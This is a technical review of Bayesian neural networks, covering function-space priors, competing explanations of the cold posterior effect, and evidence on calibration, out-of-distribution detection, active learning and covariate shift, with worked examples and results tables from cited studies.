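Few people have beliefs about functions of photographs that they could write as a kernel. The kernel Tran and colleagues used measures the distance between images pixel by pixel. Moving a photograph of a dog slightly to the left can change most of its pixels, so the kernel may treat the two versions as quite different. A convolutional network already treats them as similar before training.

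A network that matched such a Gaussian process exactly would make the same predictions as the process. Wilson and Izmailov's Gaussian process with a smooth kernel reached 54.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below the 88.2 percent of Tran and colleagues' best network. A perfect match would bring back the simpler model that the network was supposed to improve on, which is another form of MacKay's worry about infinite networks. Tran and colleagues probably avoided this because they tuned only a few numbers per layer, which left the convolutional structure in place. They acknowledge that choosing a Gaussian process as the target is "essentially heuristic".

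People do have some usable beliefs about image classifiers. Before training, a classifier should not assign most images to the same class. Tran and colleagues reproduced this fault of the N(0,1) prior in a small network for handwritten digits, and matching the prior to a Gaussian process largely removed it. A classifier's predictions should also be uncertain for images unlike those in its training set. When Tran and colleagues tested the trained digit network on pictures of other characters, its predictions were less confident with the matched priors than with the unmatched ones, and less confident than those of a deep ensemble.

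Priors on functions are even harder to specify for text. Adding "not" to a sentence changes few characters but can reverse its meaning, so a prior that favours similar outputs for similar strings would often be wrong. Tran and colleagues tested their approach on images and tables of measurements, so their experiments don't show whether it would help a language model.

One way around this is to define the prior on representations from another network. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) did this for drug molecules, each represented by 768 numbers from a chemistry model. They trained one network to imitate samples from a Gaussian process, froze it, and added its output to that of a trainable network. They then searched for molecules that bind strongly to the protein EGFR among 13,201 known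 inhibitors and about 33,000 computer-generated molecules. Their method found equally strong binders in up to five times fewer rounds of testing than a baseline that always picked the molecules with the best predictions. A Gaussian process also produced the labels for the generated molecules, which may have favoured their prior, but the reduction was up to tenfold on a real library of molecules.

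Engineers could apply the same idea to text by using representations from a language model. The prior would then be that passages with similar representations should have similar outputs, and it would only be as good as the measure of similarity those representations provide.

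## Whether poor priors explain cold posteriors

Bayesian neural networks often predict better when the posterior is narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect. It is awkward for defenders of the method, because departing from Bayes' rule should not help if the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all sound. Researchers at first partly blamed the default Gaussian prior. Later experiments traced much of the effect to other causes, although the prior seems responsible in some kinds of network.

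### Cooling a posterior

The temperature T is a number that controls how concentrated the posterior is:

p_T(θ|D) ∝ [p(D|θ) p(θ)]^(1/T).

At T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures exaggerate differences in density, so at T = 0.1 a weight setting with twice the density of another ends up with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate.

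Many variational methods cool only the likelihood and leave the prior alone:

p(D|θ)^(1/T) p(θ).

They do this by multiplying the Kullback–Leibler penalty by a factor below 1. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, calls this version "tempered" and the other "cold". The table shows both versions for the one-weight example, with prior N(0,1), noise variance 1 and one observation of y = 2 at x = 1.

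| What one cools | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | Limit as T approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole posterior | N(1, 0.5) | N(1, 0.05) | 1, the MAP estimate |
| Only the likelihood | N(1, 0.5) | N(1.82, 0.09) | 2, the best fit to the data |

Cooling the likelihood to T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting each observation ten times. Cooling the whole posterior also counts the prior ten times, so the mean stays where it was. If the prior is normal, counting it ten times divides its variance by ten. A cold posterior with prior variance τ² is therefore identical to a tempered posterior with prior variance Tτ², and results about one apply to the other once the prior variance is adjusted.

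### Why a better cold posterior is a bad sign

If the true weights are drawn from the prior and the outputs follow the likelihood, no other way of using the data has a lower expected log loss than the exact posterior predictive. In the example, the next output at x = 1 has mean 1 and variance 1.5, with 0.5 from uncertainty about the slope and 1 from the noise. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 lowers the predicted variance to 1.05 and raises the expected log loss by 0.036.

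This holds on average over many draws from the prior. On a single problem, a cold posterior can do better by luck. If the true slope were exactly 1, the narrower prediction would be better. But when low temperatures help a lot on several datasets, luck is a poor explanation, and something is probably wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the approximation to the posterior.

### The experiments that raised the problem

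Wenzel and colleagues measured the effect in two networks with N(0,1) priors. One was the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 described earlier, and the other classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They used stochastic gradient MCMC, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of training examples, adds random noise, and skips the step that accepts or rejects moves.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy and test loss improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged predictions were better than those at T = 1 and those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. On both datasets, the ordinary network predicted better than the Bayesian average at T = 1.

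Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used low temperatures without drawing much attention to it. One had used T = 1/√n because of a programming mistake. Several variational papers had multiplied the penalty by factors between 1/2 and 1/100,000. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

To test whether inaccurate sampling caused the effect, they generated labels from a small network with weights drawn from its prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. Their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed closely, and both did best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, changing the batch size from 32 to 256 did not remove the effect. They concluded that their sampler was accurate enough, although the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo covered only networks with up to three layers of ten units.

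The evidence about the prior was more suggestive. Changing the variance of the normal prior did not remove the cold posterior effect, and the best temperature fell as networks became deeper or wider. Networks drawn from the N(0,1) prior also put most images in the same few classes. They concluded that the prior was implicated but might not be the only cause.

Their conclusions gave less weight to another test, in which they retrained the ResNet without data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) or batch normalisation (which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch). The best accuracy was then 87.8 percent, at T = 0.019, compared with 87.1 percent at T = 1, and the test losses were almost identical. They called this result slightly inconclusive, but doubted that such techniques explained the effect because the film-review network had used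 neither.

### Data augmentation

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reported good results at T = 1. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on similar networks with 512 specialised processors, computing every gradient on the whole training set. For the film reviews, they tried six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, with 40 samples at each. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log probability for the test labels.

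They also reran Wenzel and colleagues' published code with its default settings, and the film-review network reached 85.5 percent accuracy at T = 1, compared with 81 percent in the original paper. The poor performance on text may therefore have come from the sampler's settings. Wenzel and colleagues' own results support this explanation, because larger batches improved that network's predictions at T = 1.

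On CIFAR-10, the published code did reproduce the effect. Izmailov and colleagues used the original stochastic sampler, with and without augmentation, and with either batch normalisation or filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately. They did not run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at several temperatures on these images, which would have required an enormous amount of computation. The table shows the test accuracies.

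| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowered it without augmentation. The type of normalisation made no difference to this pattern.

The way samplers count augmented images suggests a reason. At each step, the sampler sees a random variant of each image. If there are K equally likely variants x₁ to x_K, the sampler in effect replaces the image's log likelihood with the average

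(1/K) Σₖ log p(y|xₖ,θ).

Each variant then counts as 1/K of an observation, and cooling the likelihood to T = 1/K would give every variant full weight. Wenzel and colleagues flipped their images and shifted them by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 variants. Because these all show the same object, they carry less information than 162 separate photographs, but probably more than one photograph. If so, a temperature between 1/162 and 1 corrects for undercounting the data and has little to do with the prior over weights.

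### Priors based on trained networks

Even if augmentation explains the effect in a ResNet, a bad prior could be responsible in other networks. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) by designing priors that more closely resemble the weights of trained networks. They first trained ordinary networks without weight decay and inspected the resulting weights.

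In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, large weights were more common than in a normal distribution. A Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|θ|/b), fitted the tails better. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights in the same 3 × 3 filter tended to be similar. Fortuin and colleagues therefore tried heavy-tailed priors (Laplace and Student-t) and a normal prior with correlations inside each filter. In the correlated prior, weights a distance d apart had a correlation of exp(−d), which is 0.37 for immediate neighbours and 0.06 for opposite corners.

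In fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed priors gave considerably better accuracy and log probability at T = 1 than the normal prior, and the cold posterior effect disappeared or even reversed. This is the clearest evidence from image classification that a poor weight prior can cause the effect, although the networks had only three layers and the images were simple pictures of digits and clothes.

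Convolutional networks trained on the same images, however, performed similarly under all the priors at T = 1. Cooling improved predictions under the normal priors and worsened them under the heavy-tailed ones. The heavy-tailed priors thus removed the cold posterior effect without improving predictions. The size of the effect is therefore a poor measure of a prior's quality unless one also looks at performance.

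In a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the correlated prior improved predictions, but mostly at low temperatures, so it increased the cold posterior effect. When Fortuin and colleagues turned off data augmentation, the effect almost vanished, which agrees with the results of Izmailov and colleagues. Fortuin and colleagues concluded that a misspecified prior can cause cold posteriors in fully connected networks but drew no firm conclusion about ResNets, where some untested prior might still remove the effect.

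### Labels that are cleaner than the model assumes

Aitchison attributes cold posteriors mainly to the likelihood. The creators of CIFAR-10 told its labellers that including a bad example was worse than leaving out a good one. Its labels are therefore more reliable than they would be for randomly chosen photographs, and the standard likelihood does not account for this.

Suppose S people label each image independently, and an image enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability that all of them choose label y is

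p(y|x,θ)^S,

which is the ordinary likelihood cooled to T = 1/S. If each person says "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, three people all say "cat" with probability 0.729 and "dog" with probability 0.001. With the remaining probability of 0.27 they disagree, and the image is left out.

Aitchison's model also gives a meaning to a formula that Wenzel and colleagues had rejected. Wilson and Izmailov had proposed that a cold posterior is just an exact posterior with a sharper likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues replied that probabilities raised to the power 1/T no longer sum to one across the classes, and that rescaling them produces a different posterior. Adding an extra outcome can account for the missing probability, but they considered this un-Bayesian because the outcome could never occur. In Aitchison's model, the extra outcome occurs whenever labellers disagree. A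 full analysis would need the discarded images, though, so 1/S only approximates the best temperature.

Aitchison tested the theory on galaxy photographs from the Galaxy Zoo project, where about 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. As the temperature fell, the test error changed by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies but only about 20 percent on the random ones. Aitchison applied the same random rotations to both datasets, so augmentation does not explain the difference.

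In a second test, Aitchison trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for which other researchers had collected about 50 labels each. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per image, but much less with all 50. This is weaker support than it seems, because 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times as strong, which is nearly the same as cooling it to T = 1/50. Aitchison acknowledges the similarity and argues that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway. But any theory in which the standard likelihood is too weak would predict the same result.

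A third test added random errors to the labels. The cold posterior effect shrank as the errors became more common and eventually reversed. Aitchison takes this as evidence against a bad prior, because noise in the labels should not affect whether a weight prior is suitable. But it can, since a prior over weights also implies how confident the network should be about labels. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that common priors assume far too much label noise for clean datasets such as CIFAR-10. If so, adding errors would make those priors more suitable.

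Adlam and colleagues also show that in Gaussian process regression, every positive temperature gives a valid posterior under a modified prior. Similarly, in the one-weight example, cooling to T = 0.1 gave N(1, 0.05), which is also the exact posterior if the prior variance and the noise variance are both 0.1. Cooling would therefore correct the mistake of assuming ten times too much variance in both. Classification has no exact equivalent, but the example shows why it can be hard to say whether the prior or the likelihood is at fault.

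Reviews of this literature disagree about how to classify two papers' explanations of cold posteriors. Cheng and colleagues list Kapoor and colleagues (2022) and Noci and colleagues (2021) among those who blame the likelihood. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, classify Kapoor's paper under misspecified priors and Noci's under combinations of causes.

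Curation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10. The labels are equally clean with or without augmentation, yet the effect largely disappeared without it. Roughly a hundred labellers would also have had to agree on each label to account for a best temperature of 0.01. Undercounting augmented images cannot fully explain the effect either. Cheng and colleagues report that Nabarro and colleagues (2022) treated augmentation in a principled Bayesian way and found that the effect could persist.

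### When the approximation is too uncertain

Odgers and colleagues show that cold posteriors can help even when the prior and likelihood are both correct and there is no data augmentation. The cause in this case is mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent. They prove that in linear regression this method underestimates the variance of the weights but overestimates the variance of predictions for inputs like the training data. The overestimate contradicts the usual view among statisticians that the method underestimates uncertainty.

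Take a linear model with P weights, each with the prior N(0,1), and a noise variance of 1. In all n training examples, every input feature equals 1/√P. The data then determine only the sum of the weights. The exact posterior variance of the prediction at this input, not counting noise, is 1/(1 + n). For a normal posterior, the mean-field variance of each weight is one divided by its diagonal entry in the precision matrix, which here gives

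1/(1 + n/P).

Since the input has length 1 and the approximation treats the weights as independent, this is also the mean-field variance of the prediction. The table shows the result for n = 100, for the training input and for an input at right angles to it. In this model, cooling multiplies the mean-field variance by T, so the last column gives the temperature at which the mean-field variance matches the exact variance.

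| Weights | Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Matching temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Like the training data | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.50 |
| 2 | At right angles | 1 | 0.0196 | 51 |
| 1,024 | Like the training data | 0.0099 | 0.911 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | At right angles | 1 | 0.911 | 1.10 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance on the training data is 92 times too large and close to the prior variance of 1. In the exact posterior, any two weights have a correlation of only about −0.001, but together the correlations across more than 500,000 pairs make the sum precise. Mean-field inference leaves them out, so it could make the sum precise only by making every weight very precise, and the penalty for that grows with the number of weights. Similarly, Coker and colleagues proved that wide mean-field networks can fail to learn from their data.

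Cooling can correct the predictions for familiar inputs here, but the same temperature makes predictions for other inputs too confident. With two weights, the variance at right angles was already 51 times too small before any cooling. Odgers and colleagues found a similar pattern in regression on real datasets with 500 fixed nonlinear features, where they could compute the exact posterior. On the training data and similar test data, the approximation was closest to the exact posterior at temperatures below 1. For unfamiliar test inputs, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1.

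Their theorem covers linear models, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. They trained two networks on points from a sine curve with a mean-field method called IVON. Both fitted the curve reasonably well, but the network with 512 units per layer gave much less certain predictions than the one with 16, even where there was plenty of data. This is what the linear theory would suggest, although they did not compute the exact posteriors.

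### Prior families and inference methods compared

If the approximation can cause the effect on its own, a fair test of the prior has to vary the approximation as well as the prior. Cheng, Fortuin and colleagues varied both on images of handwritten digits, images of clothes and CIFAR-10. They used convolutional networks for the first two and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation. They tried normal, Laplace, Student-t and extremely heavy-tailed Cauchy priors, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷.

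They compared seven inference methods. Two were mean-field methods, IVON and the older Bayes by Backprop. One was a Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear around its trained weights. They could run it only with priors that the software supported. The other four train a group of networks, called particles, together. Each particle moves towards high posterior density while a repulsive force keeps it away from the others. The force acts on the particles' weights in two of these methods and on their predictions in the other two.

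Changing the prior family made little difference. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped at all temperatures. The priors differed somewhat on other measures, for example with one particle method on the images of clothes, but the methods differed from each other much more.

The two mean-field methods had a pronounced cold posterior effect. There was no augmentation, so undercounted images cannot be the cause. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the excess variance described by Odgers and colleagues. These methods also performed worst overall, even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation did well on log probability but had poor calibration.

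The particle methods were much less sensitive to temperature and often matched or beat an ordinary network. Those with repulsion between weights were the most stable. However, a method can be stable without approximating the posterior accurately. Cooling multiplies the pull towards high density by 1/T but does not move the peaks. If the repulsion between weights is too weak to matter, each particle settles on a peak, and the method returns much the same MAP estimates at every temperature. These estimates can predict well together, as deep ensembles do, without representing the width of the posterior.

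Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing an inference method first, then tuning the temperature, and only then spending effort on simple prior families. This advice is reasonable for the methods they tested, but it does not show that priors are unimportant. They fixed the scale of each prior, which was the setting that mattered most in several earlier experiments, and they left out correlated priors, learned priors and priors on functions. They also did little tuning, selected settings by validation accuracy, and ran each configuration three times.

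The conflict between Cheng and colleagues' results and those of Fortuin and colleagues is also limited. The strongest evidence for heavy-tailed priors came from fully connected networks, which Cheng and colleagues did not test. In convolutional networks, Fortuin and colleagues also found little difference between priors at T = 1, and their additional experiments with mean-field inference showed little sensitivity to the prior. Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues got accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 percent with three prior families.

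### A case where the prior mattered

Better evidence for the bad-prior explanation comes from reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In Q-learning, a network predicts the total future reward of each action. A Bayesian agent can explore by drawing one network from its posterior and acting on that network's predictions for a while. An overconfident posterior should be especially harmful here, because the agent may never try actions it wrongly considers bad.

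van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, nevertheless found a clear cold posterior effect. They trained agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, at temperatures from 0 to 1 and without augmentation. Lower temperatures led to higher scores, even in the game for which they had tuned the agent at T = 1. Cooling also helped in a task designed to test exploration.

They then examined the weights of ordinary agents trained on 18 other tasks. As in Fortuin and colleagues' fully connected networks, a Laplace distribution fitted the weights much better than a normal one. Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation improved scores at T = 1 without any further tuning. A prior fitted to the trained weights, with a separate flexible distribution for each layer, improved scores further and almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T =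 0 in three of the four games. The researchers had fitted this prior without using any MinAtar games, so it was not tuned to the games used for testing.

The better priors hardly changed the MAP estimates (T = 0), so the gap must have closed because the posterior average improved. In the convolutional networks, by contrast, heavy tails removed the cold posterior effect by making cold predictions worse. It is less clear that the shape of the learned prior explains all of the improvement, because the researchers did not rescale it to match the standard deviation of the normal prior.

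The likelihood was also wrong, since Bayesian Q-learning usually assumes that errors in the predicted rewards are normally distributed, and van der Vaart and colleagues statistically rejected this assumption in all 19 tasks they checked. When they gave agents an error distribution learned from a trained agent for each game, the agents did better at T = 1 than at T = 0 in three of the four games and learned nothing in the fourth. But all these agents scored much worse than those given only a better prior, apparently because the learned error distributions had sharp peaks that made training difficult.

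### Which causes apply where

Data augmentation is the best-supported cause of the cold posterior effect in residual networks sampled with stochastic gradients on CIFAR-10, and clean labels probably add to it. There is good evidence against normal priors for fully connected classifiers and Q-learning agents, because other priors improved performance at T = 1. In mean-field inference, the approximation alone can produce the effect, and heavier-tailed priors do little to remove it. The original result for film reviews seems to have depended on how the sampler was set up.

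A poor prior is therefore one of several causes of cold posteriors, and cooling is an unreliable test for a poor prior. In the earlier example of a periodic signal with a gap in the data, the default network prior led to a prediction of −1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.12, where the true value was 1. Cooling that posterior to T = 0.1 would leave the prediction unchanged and cut the standard deviation to 0.04, so the true value would be more than 60 standard deviations away instead of about 21. Although the prior was badly wrong, only a temperature above 1 would have improved the prediction.

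## What averaging over weights gains in practice

Engineers who adopt Bayesian neural networks mostly want better-calibrated probabilities, warnings about unfamiliar inputs, help deciding which data to label, and good predictions from small datasets. There are reasons to expect averaging over weights to help with all of these, but the evidence is strongest for calibration. Even when averaging helps a network flag an unfamiliar input, it can make the network's prediction for that input much worse.

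### Calibration

Wilson attributes the overconfidence of ordinary networks largely to treating one setting of the weights as certain. Averaging helps because different networks make partly different mistakes. If two networks assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses (−log p) are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The average probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51. Because −log p is convex, the loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the networks' average loss.

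Averaging also lowers confidence. When networks prefer different classes, the highest averaged probability is lower than the average of each network's highest probability. This corrects overconfidence, but averaging well-calibrated networks can produce underconfident predictions, because accuracy usually rises as confidence falls.

Sommer and Rügamer collected four recent comparisons to support their argument for sampling, two of which come from their own work with other researchers. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) developed a sampler called pSMILE that estimates gradients from small batches of data. These gradients are noisier for some weights than for others, which biases the samples, so pSMILE rescales the weights to even out the noise. It also rejects steps with unusually large numerical errors.

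They tested it on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, and on a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The table also includes two older samplers. SGHMC is a small-batch version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and cSGLD alternates between large steps that explore and small steps that collect samples. Log probability is averaged over the correct test labels, so values closer to zero are better.

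| Method | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18 log probability | Transformer accuracy | Transformer log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | −0.303 | 76.9% | −0.986 |
| SGHMC | 91.0% | −0.291 | 75.8% | −0.784 |
| cSGLD | 91.4% | −0.258 | 76.4% | −0.782 |
| pSMILE | 91.4% | −0.260 | 77.3% | −0.771 |

Compared with the ensemble, pSMILE raised the typical probability of the correct class from 0.74 to 0.77 on the ResNet and from 0.37 to 0.46 on the transformer. Accuracy improved only slightly. On the ResNet, cSGLD did about as well, so the benefit does not depend on the new sampler.

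Sommer and colleagues used the standard N(0,1) prior, which earlier experiments found describes image classifiers poorly. Their good results are some evidence that averaging can work well even with a poor prior. But their chains started from networks trained in the ordinary way, and may have stayed too close to them for the prior to have its full effect. The researchers warn that a high log probability does not show that the samples represent the posterior faithfully.

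Starting from trained networks also means that sampling adds computation on top of training. Sommer and Rügamer address this with a smaller test on aerofoil measurements, in which one chain of 1,000 samples predicted about as well as a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time to produce.

The third comparison uses a convolutional network with 73 million weights on CIFAR-10 and comes from *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024). According to Sommer and Rügamer's summary, sampling reduced the test loss from 0.56 to 0.31 and the calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005. The baseline was stochastic weight averaging, which combines weights from several points in training into one network. The figures show a large gain over a single network, but they don't compare sampling with an ensemble.

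### Variational learning at scale

Mean-field variational inference has a poor reputation in large networks, partly because of the failures described by Trippe and Turner and by Coker and colleagues. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) disputes this reputation with results from IVON, the mean-field method that Cheng and colleagues later tested.

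IVON stores a mean m and a variance s² for each weight. At each step it draws weights θ from this distribution and computes the gradient of the loss there. Multiplying the gradient by (θ − m)/s² gives a noisy estimate of the curvature for each weight. IVON keeps a running average h of these estimates, which it uses to scale its steps and to set the variance:

s² = 1/[n(h + δ)],

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the weight-decay setting. If a weight has no effect on the loss, h is zero and the variance is 1/(nδ), which is the prior variance that weight decay implies. Shen and colleagues use δ as their prior, so an engineer can choose it in the same way as for ordinary training.

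Training with IVON takes almost the same amount of compute as training with Adam, a standard optimiser. The next table compares IVON with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. It gives IVON's results for the mean weights alone and for an average over 64 sampled networks.

| Network and measure | Gradient descent | IVON, mean weights | IVON, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy | 76.6% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
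| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, calibration error | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy | 74.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, calibration error | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |

On ImageNet, averaging produced most of the gain in calibration, while the gain in accuracy came mostly from a better single network. On CIFAR-100, the mean weights were worse calibrated than the ordinary network until averaging cut their calibration error by a factor of seven. This is unusually clean evidence for averaging, because both IVON columns come from the same training run.

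Shen and colleagues also compared IVON with deep ensembles, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of five ordinary networks had 93.6 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.014. A single IVON posterior had lower accuracy, 92.7 percent, but also a lower calibration error, 0.008. Combining five IVON posteriors gave the best accuracy, 94.4 percent, but raised the calibration error to 0.029, probably because averaging already calibrated predictions made them underconfident.

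IVON did much worse in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, perhaps partly because they did little tuning. Shen and colleagues' results do not show that IVON's posterior is accurate. However, an earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior that took a great deal of computation.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

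Since networks that fit the same data can disagree about unfamiliar inputs, their disagreement can serve as a warning. A common way to measure it uses entropy, H[p] = −Σ p log p, which is high when a distribution is spread out:

disagreement = H[average of the predictions] − average of H[each prediction].

The first term is the total uncertainty, the second is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part, which measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose two networks each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 0.69 and the epistemic part is zero. If one network instead gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the total is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it is epistemic. A single network cannot distinguish these cases. The distinction is especially useful for text, where many sentences have several reasonable next words.

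The last of Sommer and Rügamer's comparisons tests this idea on a language model. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3, which holds 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights, on science textbooks. They ran ten SGHMC chains in parallel and kept the final weights of each. They removed the last word from 100 scientific statements and asked the models to supply it, first in English and then in Samoan, an unfamiliar language.

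They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a random Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a random English one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, disagreement | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| One ordinary fine-tuned model | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| Samples from one chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten parallel chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

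Sommer and Rügamer cite the improvement from 0.80 to 0.95. Two-thirds of it came from using ten models, and the rest from measuring disagreement instead of total uncertainty. Samples from one chain disagreed more about English than about Samoan, which would make their disagreement misleading as a warning. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed near one peak of the posterior, so its samples were too similar.

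The ten chains gave the correct English word a typical probability about 18 percent lower than the ordinary model did. That difference may be partly due to chance, since the ordinary model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.14 over four runs. A more serious limitation is that Duffield and colleagues did not test a plain deep ensemble of ten fine-tuned models, which might have detected Samoan equally well. Telling Samoan from English is also much easier than identifying an English question on which the model has had too little training.

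Shen and colleagues found smaller gains with images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.867 for an ordinary network and 0.892 for IVON. With photographs of flowers instead of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.863 for the ordinary network and 0.890 for IVON. Several other approximate Bayesian methods did about as well as IVON.

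Another method gets all its uncertainty from the null space, the directions in weight space that leave the training outputs unchanged. It centres a normal distribution on the trained weights, with variance 1 in those directions and zero in all others. The variance of a prediction is the squared length of its gradient's component in the null space, which is zero for training inputs and can be large for unfamiliar ones. Numerical shortcuts make the calculation possible without storing the full matrix. In memory-limited tests on large networks, the method gave better calibration than several established alternatives.

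### Choosing which data to label

The disagreement formula can also be used to choose which data to label next, a problem called active learning. It gives the mutual information between the unknown label and the weights, which is the average reduction in the posterior's entropy from learning the label. In the cat and dog example, if the two networks are equally probable, the entropy over which one is right is 0.69. If the label turns out to be "cat", the first network's probability rises to 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.06. The reduction is 0.64, the same as the disagreement. If both networks instead gave each class a probability of one half, the label would not help to choose between them, even though both are uncertain about it.

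An engineer with a million unlabelled scans could ask a radiologist to label the ones the networks disagree about most. But the scans that are most informative about the weights are not always the most useful to label. The networks may disagree most about scans from a broken machine, and labelling those may do little to improve predictions on normal scans.

The savings in Wang-Henderson and colleagues' search for drug molecules are related practical evidence, but they were looking for strong binders, and training an accurate classifier may call for different choices. Shen and colleagues used IVON's variances for a similar purpose with images that already had labels. They multiplied each image's prediction error by its predictive variance, which picked out unusual ImageNet pictures, including some that may have been mislabelled.

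### When inputs change after training

Predicting the label of an unfamiliar input is harder than flagging the input as unfamiliar. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied cases where the inputs change after training but their relation to the labels does not. They wanted to explain a surprising result from the large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study described earlier. A Bayesian ResNet-20 was over five percentage points more accurate than a MAP estimate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated versions its accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 69 percent for the MAP estimate.

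The simplest case involves pictures of handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image. Under an independent prior, the weights on these pixels therefore keep their prior distribution, as with the always-zero input described earlier. MAP training sets these weights to zero, where a normal prior has its highest density, while the Bayesian average uses random draws from the prior.

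Suppose noise changes 100 such pixels from 0 to 0.5. If the prior standard deviation is τ, the input to each hidden unit changes by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5 × √100 × τ = 5τ, while the MAP network's output does not change.

The random weights shift the average prediction of a ReLU network as well as making it more uncertain, even though their mean is zero. This happens because ReLU units replace negative values with zero but keep positive ones. If the rest of the image gives a unit an input of −2, its output in the MAP network is 0. Adding noise from these weights with a standard deviation of 5 raises its average output to 1.15. In a linear model, the random weights cancel out on average, so the mean Bayesian prediction equals the MAP prediction.

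Izmailov and colleagues prove that any linear relation among the inputs causes the same problem. Suppose every training input satisfies Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ = c₀, with the coefficients scaled so that their squares sum to one. If the weights wⱼ and bias b of a unit in the first layer have independent N(0, τ²) priors, then

Σⱼ cⱼwⱼ − c₀b

still has the distribution N(0, τ²) after training, while its MAP value is zero. For example, if two thermometers always agree during training, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. If one thermometer later fails, the prediction depends on that arbitrary difference. In a convolutional network, the relation has to hold within the small patches that the filters process, so a pixel that is always black is not enough by itself.

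The experiments support this explanation. Izmailov and colleagues added noise to digit images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP estimate. Noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both similarly. On foggy or brightened digits, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90 percent accuracy. Heavy-tailed priors did not solve the problem, and cooling the posterior gave no significant improvement on average.

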